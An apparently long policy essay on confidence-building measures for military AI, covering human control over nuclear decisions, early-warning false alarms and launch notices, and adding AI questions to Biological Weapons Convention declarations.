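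In a joint tabletop exercise, officers from both countries could play through a fictional crisis with advice from a public model, so that neither side has to reveal its own software. The organisers could usefully borrow Payne's accident rule. Partway through, they would make one team's action more severe than it had ordered and tell only that team. Its officers would then have to persuade the other team that the escalation was an accident, and the other team would have to decide whether to believe them. Each side could observe directly whether the other's officers question the model's advice and how soon they pick up the telephone, although officers may behave better in front of foreigners than at home. The game should also let players delay, consult an ally or ask for more information, options that Jensen and colleagues' multiple-choice format left out.

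Exchanges between militaries about scenarios that could escalate scored well for acceptability and impact in the UNIDIR survey, and the A Coruña document encourages tabletop exercises. Such an exercise would be a smaller step for the US and Chinese working groups that met in November 2026 than comparing real systems.

*Statements of what a model may not do.* A government could declare, for example, that no language model may judge whether a missile warning is genuine or recommend a target for a first strike. Such statements would go beyond pledges that a human will order any use of nuclear weapons, because a human may give the order on a model's advice. Like other constraints, they don't depend on predicting the software's behaviour, but they are the hardest of the four measures to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, published in June 2026, warns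 that no method exists for verifying whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. It is no easier for outsiders to prove that a model isn't being used.

The wording of any promise to limit these models would matter a great deal. If a state promised that no language model would handle early-warning alerts, visitors could ask a duty crew to show them, step by step, how an alert reaches the commander. A broader promise that no model will "shape" nuclear decisions is nearly meaningless, because even a model's summary of the morning's intelligence shapes the decisions that follow.

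## Human control over the use of nuclear weapons

Several governments have promised that people, not software, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Like other constraints on software, this promise is hard for a rival to verify. It also covers only part of the danger, since a machine launching missiles by itself is probably not the most likely way AI could start a nuclear war.

### How AI could weaken strategic stability

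Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first or in a rapid build-up. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), from a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable, describes a stable situation as one where states that want to avoid war feel no pressure to attack first, even during a crisis. War can still happen in a stable situation, but only if someone chooses to start it.

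Errors in early warning could create that pressure. Satellites and radars watch for missile launches, and software trained on examples might recognise a launch sooner than people. But no one has much data on real nuclear attacks, so engineers would have to train the software on simulated ones. Horowitz adds that an adversary or a third party might hack the software or feed it false signals.

Most alarms from even very accurate nuclear warning software would be false, because attacks are so rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that in a tense period the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000 on any given day, and that the software catches every attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 10,000 such days there would be about one real attack and ten false alarms, so an officer who trusted every alarm would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

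He would also have had nearly three years of silence, on average, in which to learn to trust the software. Horowitz cites an experiment on this kind of automation bias by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse on a monitoring task than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events it had not flagged and followed its wrong advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

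AI could also lengthen or shorten the time leaders have to decide. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between continents. Suppose a warning centre needs six minutes to assess a launch and the forces need ten to carry out an order. The leader then has 14 minutes to think. If software cuts the assessment to two minutes, the leader has 18. Against a submarine's missile that arrives in 15 minutes, the same software would give the leader three minutes instead of none. Horowitz considers this a benefit because people under less pressure reason more carefully and are more likely to notice a false warning.

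The danger comes from the use of AI in conventional warfare. If AI speeds up the fighting, leaders may fear losing their forces, or their lives, before they can make a decision. They might then plan to launch nuclear weapons on warning, before the enemy's missiles land, or authorize commanders in advance to fire them. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* describes a related risk in the Pentagon's plans to join its nuclear and conventional command systems. A state that suffers a cyberattack on its conventional command network might think that someone is trying to disable its nuclear forces.

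Better tracking of submarines and mobile missiles is a slower threat. These weapons are hard to find, so their owner can expect some to survive a first strike and be used to retaliate. That expectation could fail quickly as tracking improves. Suppose a state has 20 mobile launchers and an attacker has an 80% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 20 is about 1% (0.8 to the twentieth power). If drones and image-recognition software raise the chance for each launcher to 95%, the chance of destroying all 20 rises to about 36%.

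No rational state would attempt a disarming strike at those odds, but the state that owns the launchers doesn't know the odds. It has to guess how good its rival's software is, and a cautious planner will guess high. That state can therefore grow more afraid of being disarmed before any rival is able to disarm it.

Horowitz gives good reasons to think the means are a long way off. To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to find it, pass its position to a weapon, and get the weapon there before the launcher moves away. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 20 kilometres away when a missile with a half-hour flight arrives, and the attacker would have to solve this problem for every launcher at once. At sea, small uncrewed craft have little power, and water makes communication difficult. Watching even the British and Chinese submarines, which must pass through known narrows,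 would take very large numbers of sensors and better batteries as well as better AI.

### Why an insecure state may automate more

Horowitz's main claim is that the risks a state takes with AI will depend on how confident it is that it can retaliate. A confident state can wait to see whether an alarm is real, because it can still respond after the missiles land. It therefore gains little from faster software and could lose a great deal from an error. A state that expects to lose its whole arsenal in the first half hour may see automation as its only chance of responding.

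Horowitz suggests that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons fits this pattern. In 2018 Vladimir Putin spoke of an uncrewed underwater vehicle, called Poseidon, that would carry a huge nuclear charge. It might in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years, though its existence and closeness to deployment are disputed. Horowitz links Poseidon to Russia's sense that its conventional forces are inferior. The US Air Force, by contrast, planned for a crew on its new B-21 bomber, and the general in charge of its nuclear bombers said he liked having a man in the loop. Horowitz thinks North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation than the United States.

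Armed forces want their weapons to work, and leaders want to control when a war escalates, so they arguably have little reason to hand a warning system to software they can't fully test. Horowitz takes this argument seriously and thinks full automation is unlikely. But the wish for control is weakest in the case he worries about, because a leader who expects to be dead in ten minutes may prefer an unreliable response to none.

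The Soviet Union faced this choice with its Perimeter system. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. According to most, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not answer, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to transmit the order. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads at the time, so a large arsenal evidently did not make its leaders feel secure. This makes Horowitz's theory hard to test, since outsiders can count warheads but can't measure confidence. He says the evidence for an empirical judgement does not yet exist.

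If he is right, a state that gets better at finding its rival's missiles may endanger itself. An American programme to track China's mobile launchers, for example, could lead China to adopt faster and more automated warning systems, and a false alarm in those systems would threaten American cities. A promise to keep humans in control addresses China's automation but not the American tracking that encouraged it.

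Horowitz also expects the danger to change over time. When a technology is new, people overrate it, and automation bias is at its worst. After some accidents, they may trust it too little and ignore good software that could have exposed a false warning. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance. He thinks the risk will be greatest if governments become enthusiastic enough to deploy software that still has serious faults.

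This account is sensible for radar or the rifle but less reassuring for AI, because people need years with the same system to learn its faults, and developers now replace their models within months. Users could have to start learning again with each new version. A military would avoid this if it kept using one version for a decade, which might be worth the loss in performance for early warning.

### The promises governments have made

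Five texts and statements since 2022 say that humans must keep some role.

| Date | Who | What they said | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | France, the United Kingdom, the United States | "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | A joint working paper |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Both governments' summaries of the meeting |
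| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems | Resolution 80/23 |
| October 2026 | India | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | A speech at the United Nations |
| November 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi | Humans should be "involved" in military decisions made with AI | No written statement |

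The three Western powers wrote their version for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It includes the word "informing", so the promise covers the president and also a radar crew whose report of an attack informs the president's decision.

The 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it was still an advance, since the two countries' first official talks on AI, in Switzerland that May, had apparently not dealt with nuclear decisions. Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí* notes that the Chinese summary repeated the point in the White House's, so neither side could later say that the other had invented it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls the consensus encouraging but argues that it overshadows a harder problem, which is that AI elsewhere in the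 command system may give leaders false confidence in what they are told. A president could therefore abide by the understanding and still order a launch because of a mistaken warning.

According to Horowitz, France, China, the United Kingdom and the United States have said they will not integrate AI into key nuclear decisions. Russia is not on his list. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India endorsed the principle in a speech on 19 October 2026 and acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions".

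### The vote on AI in nuclear command

Mexico proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on this subject in autumn 2025. The First Committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. According to United Nations records, the nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the text or abstained, so China, which is not on that list, must have abstained.

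The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) makes two requests that amount to confidence-building measures. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that their command systems will remain under human control and will not autonomously initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons. It also asks them to tell other governments, voluntarily and without harming national security, how they carry out those policies. The text quotes the US–China understanding and the French and British policy with approval.

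Three of the states that voted against the resolution had therefore already promised most of what it called for. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered also on behalf of the United Kingdom and the United States, objects that the resolution does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and then restates the three states' commitment to human control. The objection has some basis, because the only benefits the resolution mentions concern disarmament, such as better verification. It omits the possibility that faster detection could give a leader more time.

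That seems a weak reason to vote against a non-binding text, and the American delegation may have had a broader one. Bjertén and Varella (2025) report in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* that the delegation told the committee the other resolution on military AI risked creating a "global governance regime". They write for a campaign that favours disarmament, and read the votes of the nuclear-armed states as a sign of grave danger. The French statement suggests a less alarming explanation, which is that these three governments are willing to say humans will stay in control, but want to choose the wording themselves and don't want the Assembly to ask how they keep that control.

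RSIS values the resolution mainly as a platform for further talks. The resolution placed the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026, though this does not oblige anyone to propose a new text. The first review conference of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons also called for human control. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that the 75 countries committed to abolition addressed the call to all nuclear-armed states. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

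### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, nine months after the expiry of New START, the treaty that had capped American and Russian strategic weapons. In a joint declaration, they repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, notes that all three governments published similar versions of the declaration.

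The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the declaration sets no date for the dialogue and announces no arms-control talks. Putin said afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. The text, which Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026) prints in full, does not mention AI.

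The understanding on AI came from Trump's separate meeting with Xi. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on CNBC the next day, using the Trump administration's term for AI, "SI", short for "super intelligence". News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he said in the same interview that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

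The first of these promises would require a person to take part whenever an air-defence battery used AI to choose a target, while the second would apply only to an action the size of an invasion. Either one covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control", since a person who only receives a copy of the order might count as involved.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the 2026 talks included the agreement. A Chinese officer who wanted to know what Xi had accepted would have to rely on the US Treasury secretary's televised remarks. The 2026 understanding is therefore weaker evidence of a shared commitment than the narrower one of 2024. Trump and Xi also agreed, as Global Times reported, to draw up an action plan on strategic stability, and their officials could write the understanding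 into it.

### What a rival learns from such a promise

Two command posts can both leave the decision to a human but give that person very different degrees of control. In one, an officer who receives an alert has several minutes, can check it against a separate radar, and knows that her superiors will not punish her for doubting the machine. In the other, an officer has 30 seconds and a button marked "confirm", and has confirmed every alert in every drill. Satellite images cannot show this difference, and an invited visitor would see a rehearsed demonstration.

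On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on watch at a Soviet early-warning centre when the new satellite system, Oko, indicated an American missile launch and then four more. He correctly told his superiors that it was a malfunction. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

Petrov expected an American attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, not five, and the ground radars had picked up nothing. He also knew that the Oko warning system was new and did not fully trust it. Without the radars, or after ten years in which Oko had never been wrong, he might have passed on the warning. None of the promises to keep nuclear weapons under human control requires a second source of information or enough time to consult it, although these did as much to protect the world in 1983 as the presence of a human being.

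Petrov said he was later reprimanded for failing to keep his log properly. An officer who hears that story may conclude that agreeing with the computer is safer.

The promise alone is therefore weak evidence for a rival. A state also gives up little by making it, because most armed forces would want a person to give the order anyway. Even Perimeter might have satisfied the 2024 wording, since by most accounts a local commander would still have had to fire the missiles.

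The same commitment can have more effect inside a military. A contractor may offer a warning system that needs no crew, or a general may want to save money on night watches. An official who opposes such a plan can cite the president's commitment, and the plan's supporters then have to explain how it is consistent with that commitment. This only works if the people who design and buy the systems know about the commitment and think it applies to them. A paragraph in a published doctrine is more likely to reach them than a television interview. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) includes meaningful human control among five principles for using AI in nuclear forces, and also identifies uses, such as predictive maintenance, where AI could save work at less risk. A ministry needs that kind of detail to turn a general commitment into instructions.

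A promise also gives the other side a reason to ask questions. Without one, an American who asked how Chinese crews handle a missile warning would sound like a spy. With one, he can ask what it means in practice:

- Which steps between the sensor and the leader does software carry out alone?
- Can the crew see the original data as well as the software's conclusion?
- Does a second, independent sensor have to agree before the warning goes further?
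- What happens if nobody at headquarters answers?

China and the United States would probably both refuse to answer the last question. The others are about procedure and don't require either side to reveal where its radars are weak. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make. He also thinks there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war.

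Trainers could distinguish the two command posts by inserting false alarms into drills without warning the crew and counting how many the crew reject. If the crew accept all of 50 false alarms, their review is adding nothing. Governments would be reluctant to share the count, because a crew that rejects nearly every false alarm may also dismiss a real attack, which might tempt a rival to strike. They could instead share the method and confirm that they run such drills every year. A rival would still have to take their word for it, but a specific statement is easier to expose as false than a general one, since hundreds of people would know if the drills had never happened.

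### The notice that did not reach the radar crews

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw an object rise quickly on a path like that of a missile from an American submarine. One possible explanation was a single warhead meant to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, and officers activated the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear response. Within minutes they could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

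Specialists disagree about how dangerous this was. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time, but relations with the United States were fairly good and no other missiles appeared, so he had strong reasons to wait.

Norway had notified Russia and other countries of the launch weeks earlier, but the notice reached the Russian government and not the crews on duty. The transparency measure had formally worked, yet the operators knew no more than if Norway had said nothing. They could even have reasoned that a seemingly unannounced launch was more suspicious than usual.

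Better software would not have helped much. Petrov's satellites mistook sunlit clouds for missiles, and a better classifier might have prevented that alarm if it had been trained on such images. In 1995 the radar correctly measured a real rocket, but the operators had not seen the letter giving notice of the launch. A model trained on the flight paths of submarine missiles might have reached the same wrong conclusion as the operators, only faster and with a high confidence score.

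The United States and the Soviet Union had a stricter procedure for their own missiles. Under an agreement of 31 May 1988, each must give the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notices go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are staffed at all hours in the two capitals. The agreement did not cover the Norwegian rocket because it was not a strategic missile and was not American.

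It also lets a navy keep its submarine's location secret. For a launch at sea, the navy need only name the body of water or the quarter of the ocean, which is enough for the other side to recognise the launch but not to find the submarine.

Missile launches are unusually well suited to advance notice. A launch happens at a definite time, the other side will detect it anyway, and it can check by radar within minutes whether the notice was true. Installing a new AI model in a command post has none of these features. A government that announced an update to its warning software would give its rival almost nothing to check against its own observations, and might reveal that its crews were still learning to use the software.

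Advance notice is better suited to tests of uncrewed craft. Suppose the United States planned to test a group of autonomous underwater vehicles that search for submarines. If China detected them near its missile submarines during a crisis, it might think that a first strike was coming. The United States could announce the dates and a broad area of sea, as the 1988 agreement allows for submarine launches, and promise to stay out of certain waters. China could partly check this with its own sensors. The notice would not ease China's long-term fear that the technology works, and might add to it.

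States could also report false alarms. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, when either could create a risk of nuclear war. A version for AI would add cases where software classified something harmless as an attack and a person overruled it. The state reporting the error could give the date and the general cause, such as weather or a satellite re-entering the atmosphere, without revealing how the sensor works. Both sides would benefit from learning about natural events that might cause similar errors in their own software. But it would be difficult to tell a rival during a crisis that a computer had just reported an attack, and a report a week later might be the most that either side would accept.

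Given the failure of 1995, a more modest improvement would be to check that notices reach the radar crew on duty. Twice a year, one government could send a test notice at a time of its choosing, and the other would have to return a code that only that crew, not the foreign ministry, could supply.

Warning software should show each launch notice beside the radar track and keep following the track, so that the crew can see whether the rocket goes where its owner said it would. Feeding notices straight into the software would avoid the risk that someone forgets to pass them on. If the software also marked expected rockets as harmless without involving the crew, it could prevent false alarms, but an attacker could then announce a test and launch a real missile in the same hour, or forge a notice from a third country.

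## Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention and AI in biology

Radar can confirm a launch notice within minutes, but there is no such check in biology, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon and neither is visible from outside the building. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, prohibits its 189 member states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Since 1987 its members have relied on an annual exchange of forms. The exchange is a CBM for a technology that rivals can't observe, so its record is useful evidence of how declarations about AI might fare.

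### What the forms ask

Members agreed on the exchange at a review conference in 1986, to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" about one another's peaceful research. Scientific experts worked out the procedure in 1987. Members added forms in 1991, and in 2011 they revised some and deleted one on contacts between scientists. Each state should report by 15 April on the previous calendar year. UNODA's *Confidence Building Measures* lists the six remaining subjects. None of them mentions AI, but the last column of this table shows where it might come up.

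| Form | Subject | Possible connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | Research centres and laboratories; national biological defence programmes | A defence laboratory that designs proteins with AI |
| B | Outbreaks of infectious disease and similar events caused by toxins | None |
| C | Encouraging the publication of results and the use of knowledge | Policy on publishing sensitive AI findings |
| E | Laws, regulations and other measures | Rules on AI design tools or on DNA orders |
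| F | Past offensive and defensive research programmes | None |
| G | Vaccine production facilities | Little |

A company that trains a model on genetic data but owns no laboratory would probably not appear on any of these forms.

Suppose satellite photographs show a neighbouring country building a laboratory with unusually heavy ventilation. If the country's next declaration lists it as a public-health laboratory and names the ministry that funds it, foreign analysts can compare this with published papers and job advertisements. They still can't see what the staff do inside, but an honest declaration gives them a reason to worry less.

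A dishonest state can also fill in the declaration form. Russia told other members in August 2025 that it had submitted declarations every year since 1987. For the first few of those years, the Soviet Union was running a large secret biological weapons programme, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

### Who reports, and who reads the reports

The latest official count, in the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), is 108 confidence-building returns by 12 September 2025, or 57% of members. The unit, which collects the returns, expected the 2025 total to beat the record of 113. Members set that record in 2024, a year after the total first passed 100, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025).

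Participation has improved. In a briefing transcribed by the United Nations (2025), the unit's chief, Daniel Feakes, said that the number of members that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. But only 67 states met the 2025 deadline, and only 63, a third of the membership, had reported in each of the last six years. UNODA advises governments in *How to submit* (2024) that a late return is much better than none. That is sensible advice, but other states can't tell whether a return is missing because officials are overworked or because the government doesn't want to disclose something.

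Many governments lack the means to prepare returns. At a workshop in late 2024, the unit polled about 60 of the officials who prepare them. About 42% had been involved for only one or two years, and about half said they needed guidance or substantial help. Officials in many countries have no legal authority to demand information from other ministries. Since 2022 the unit has run 55 training events for 1,888 people, and Feakes attributed much of the rise in returns to such outreach. Voluntary donations pay for most of it, and he warned that the gains could be reversed if the money stopped.

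Lack of will is harder to measure. Feakes said that states that seldom or never report had told the unit little about their reasons. The poll suggests, though, that even states that take part may not care much about the result. Only 7% of the officials regularly read other countries' returns, and 59% hardly ever or never did, which limits how much the returns can reassure anyone. Intelligence analysts might read them more closely, since the officials who fill in the forms may not be the ones whose job is to study foreign laboratories. Still, 77% of those polled saw value in discussing the returns collectively, which members do not yet do.

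The quality of returns also varies. Feakes reported that states answer the same questions in different ways. In *BWC confidence building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues also list a shortage of analysis, doubts about whether returns are complete and accurate, and restricted access. Governments can make a return public or limit it to other members, and 65% of those submitted by August 2025 were restricted, so outside researchers could not check them.

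The forms have not changed much since 1991, and science has advanced faster than they have. Members disagree about what to add. Russia wants states to declare military biomedical work they carry out abroad, and plants that make animal vaccines. Ireland wants the forms to cover technological developments and supports a review every five years. Iran argued that members already update the forms in practice and don't need a new procedure, although the last update was 14 years before its delegate spoke.

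### What AI adds to the risk

AI could help someone make a biological weapon in two main ways. Chatbots can explain published science and give advice when laboratory work goes wrong. This helps people with little training most. Biological design tools, which are trained on genetic or protein data, can propose molecules that don't exist in nature. Using their proposals takes skill and equipment, so these tools are more useful to people who already have both.

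In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of chatbots in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks chosen to resemble work with viruses. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

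The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help at all. If AI had really doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have failed to detect the difference about seven times in ten. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant.

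In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the company's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not its threshold for novel ones. This finding is compatible with the trial's result, although the two seem opposed. More than a year of development separates the models. The trial also measured what beginners managed to do in hands-on work, while a threshold is a company's judgement about what a model could contribute to an attempt. A model can give correct advice that a novice fails to carry out but that might save a trained chemist a month. Reaching a threshold is also a reason for stricter safeguards, so a cautious developer will want to declare it before the proof is complete.

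Neither finding establishes how dangerous current models are. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have been published, and outsiders can't easily check a company's assessment of its own product. Anthropic's distinction between known and novel weapons is still useful for diplomats. A state worried about known weapons should ask who can get materials and advice. It would also have to ask, if it is worried about novel weapons, whether its defences, such as vaccines and detection systems, are designed for the wrong threats.

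The newest developments concern design tools. In August 2026 the chair of the BWC's working group, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, told delegates about recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that he saw both new security problems and important opportunities for medicine. The novice trial tested general chatbots and people without experience, so it has no bearing on that kind of work.

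Specialists also disagree about whether diplomacy can help. Khotcholava (2026), writing for UNIDIR in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover risks from AI. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an international agreement on the subject "disconnected from reality". Adding a few questions to an existing form would be much less ambitious than the agreements he criticizes, since it would not limit anybody's research, but it would also achieve less.

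### Questions a form could ask

DNA-order screening is a good subject to start with. Companies make DNA to order for laboratories all over the world. Those that screen compare each requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. Screening matters more as AI improves, because a design on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it, and many people would have to order the material from a supplier. But a supplier that doesn't screen can undo the caution of those that do, because a customer they refuse can order from it instead after a delay of only a few days.

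A form that covered AI might therefore ask three things:

- Do national rules apply to AI tools that design biological molecules, and which agency is responsible for them?
- Must companies that make DNA to order screen both orders and customers?
- Which official should another government contact about a suspicious order or a dangerous finding?

These questions concern laws and people, which change more slowly than AI models. Other states can also check the answers by reading the law and calling the number, so the questions would pass the 2013 space experts' test of outside confirmation. The answers would mainly reduce uncertainty about rivals, though a government that had to name a responsible agency might also notice that it lacked one. They would not make AI's progress in biology easier to predict.

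The internal effect of preparing a return could be the more valuable one. CBW Events observes that the process gets ministries to talk to each other when they otherwise wouldn't, and exposes gaps. Asianet Newsable's *Biggest gap in bioweapons governance is 'international situation'* reports that India has proposed a national framework covering high-risk agents, oversight of research that could be misused, domestic reporting, incident management and training. On a form, states could declare whether they have arrangements in each area without disclosing what those arrangements contain.

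A "no" on the screening question would help criminals slightly by showing them where to place an order. But laws are normally public, and a customer can find out whether a supplier asks questions by trying to buy from it. In return, neighbouring countries would learn where to offer help or apply pressure, which seems worth the small loss of secrecy.

Workload is a more serious objection. CBW Events points out that simpler forms might contain less useful information, while longer ones might bring fewer returns. An official who can't compel the health ministry to answer will have even less success with a private AI company. It would therefore be wiser to add the questions to Form E, which already covers legislation, than to create a seventh form. A state with no rules on the subject could answer quickly.

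The form should not ask what a country's most capable models can do in biology, what questions are used to test them, or what weaknesses are known in screening, because the answers could help someone make a weapon. Restricting the return to members would still give too many people access. Every member government may read it, and by August 2025 the electronic platform had more than 440 registered users from 126 states.

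### Findings too dangerous to declare

In most cases where CBMs have been tried, disclosure puts the state that makes it at risk. A navy that reveals its position may lose a ship. In biology, a full account of a dangerous capability may also endanger everyone else, including the state that reads it, because the account can spread the capability. This conflict between openness and safety is clear in Form C, which encourages states to publish the results of biological research and dates from a time when openness was the obvious proof of good faith. A government that withholds a result for public safety now looks much like one hiding a weapons programme.

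In a 2025 study in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues found that AI could redesign harmful proteins in ways that some screening software for DNA orders did not recognise. The work was done on computers, so it did not show that the redesigned proteins would function. Before publishing, the team worked privately with makers of screening software on a fix, which caught most but not all of the designs.

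Their article describes the weakness in general terms. They gave the sensitive data and code to an independent organisation, which considers who is asking and why before it releases anything, and sets stricter conditions for more hazardous material. Under this system of tiered access, the public learns that a problem exists and that people have worked on it, while those who can repair the software get the details.

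The arrangement was workable because a remedy was available before the article appeared, few organisations needed to apply it, and the makers of the software wanted it to work. Findings about AI won't always have these advantages. If nobody knows how to defend against a newly discovered capability, tiered access gives defenders time, but another team may make the same discovery next year and publish it in full. Withholding details also does harm when defenders are left out, since a DNA supplier in a country that nobody thought to consult would remain vulnerable.

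Governments would disagree over who should be the gatekeeper. Neither the United States nor Russia is likely to let the other's officials decide which of its citizens may read a finding. The BWC's support unit has only four staff, too few to take on the work. The convention's members have also argued for decades over export controls, with importing countries challenging refusals to sell them biological equipment and exporters insisting on their right to refuse. In August 2026 India suggested that any verification arrangements should be "equal and non-discriminatory". A system that gave sensitive findings to readers in Boston but not in Tehran would revive that dispute, even if the refusal were justified.

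A more realistic step would be for states to declare their procedure for withholding results, but not the results themselves. On Form C, a state could say that it withholds some results about AI and biology, name the body that decides, and explain how a foreign scientist or screening company can apply for access. It could also report how many applications it received and refused. Other governments would notice if it had turned down every foreign applicant, but they would still have to take its word that the withheld results were defensive.

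An annual form is too slow when a finding puts another country at immediate risk, so the contact point matters more. Suppose a government laboratory finds that a widely used design tool makes a particular danger much easier to produce. It could call its counterparts abroad, say which tool is affected, and ask them to have the developer withdraw or repair it, without explaining how to reproduce the problem. The counterparts would have to take the warning on trust, which they are more likely to do if they have already dealt with the same official over something less alarming, such as a suspicious order.

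### A treaty with an organisation behind it

Chemical weapons come under a separate treaty, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague employs inspectors to check that states comply. The OPCW and Morocco held a global conference on AI in Rabat in October 2024, and the organisation's Scientific Advisory Board has since set up a temporary working group on the subject, covering both misuse and how AI could help with the OPCW's own work. Although this does not make AI's effect on chemistry more predictable, a state's answer to a question about AI could reach specialists with the authority to follow it up. The BWC's support unit has four staff, who can record that a form has arrived but have no such authority.

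### Four years of negotiation in Geneva

Since 2023, BWC members have been trying to strengthen the treaty through a working group that decides by consensus. Its agenda includes CBMs, verification and a standing mechanism for scientific advice. The *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which Ambassador Meyer circulated in October 2025, proposes more CBM training, a network of experts to help with returns, and permission to submit partial returns as a first step. It also proposes a review of the CBM forms, starting at the next review conference in 2027 and repeated once every five-year cycle. Its section on science encourages states to scan for "emerging and converging technologies" that could be misused, a phrase broad enough to cover AI.

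Progress has depended on matters outside biology. The annual meeting of all members in December 2025 was scheduled for three days, but the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that delegates could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure and finished on the first day. About a dozen delegations spoke that day, and CBW Events (2025) reports that none explicitly supported Russia's position in the dispute. Earlier that month, Meyer had told an Indian news agency that the biggest gap in the control of biological weapons was the "international situation", and that diplomats move far more slowly than science.

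By August 2026 he was visibly losing patience. On the first day of that month's session, delegates refused in public to confirm several paragraphs they had accepted in private, and he sent them home early to consider whether they wanted to be serious. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions, but that week the United States also held out alone against wording on the geographical and gender balance of scientific experts.

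The section on CBMs was among the successes. Peru drafted a compromise between changing the forms and encouraging other, voluntary transparency measures. On 21 August Iran and the United States both asked for more time to study it, which Meyer called a rare agreement between them. Australia then objected that a small delegation could not attend every side meeting and had not seen the text. Australia soon withdrew the objection, and delegates approved the paragraph, according to a United Nations transcript of the closing meeting.

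For AI, the scientific mechanism may matter more than the forms. Delegates provisionally agreed that a group reviewing science would report to members every year and compile its findings for each five-yearly conference. They also agreed that it could set up temporary groups on particular subjects, and AI in biology would be an obvious choice. An annual report would lag behind AI models that change within months, but governments could at least learn from it which of their assumptions were out of date. Scientists can also discuss where the technology is heading without any country having to disclose its own laboratories' findings.

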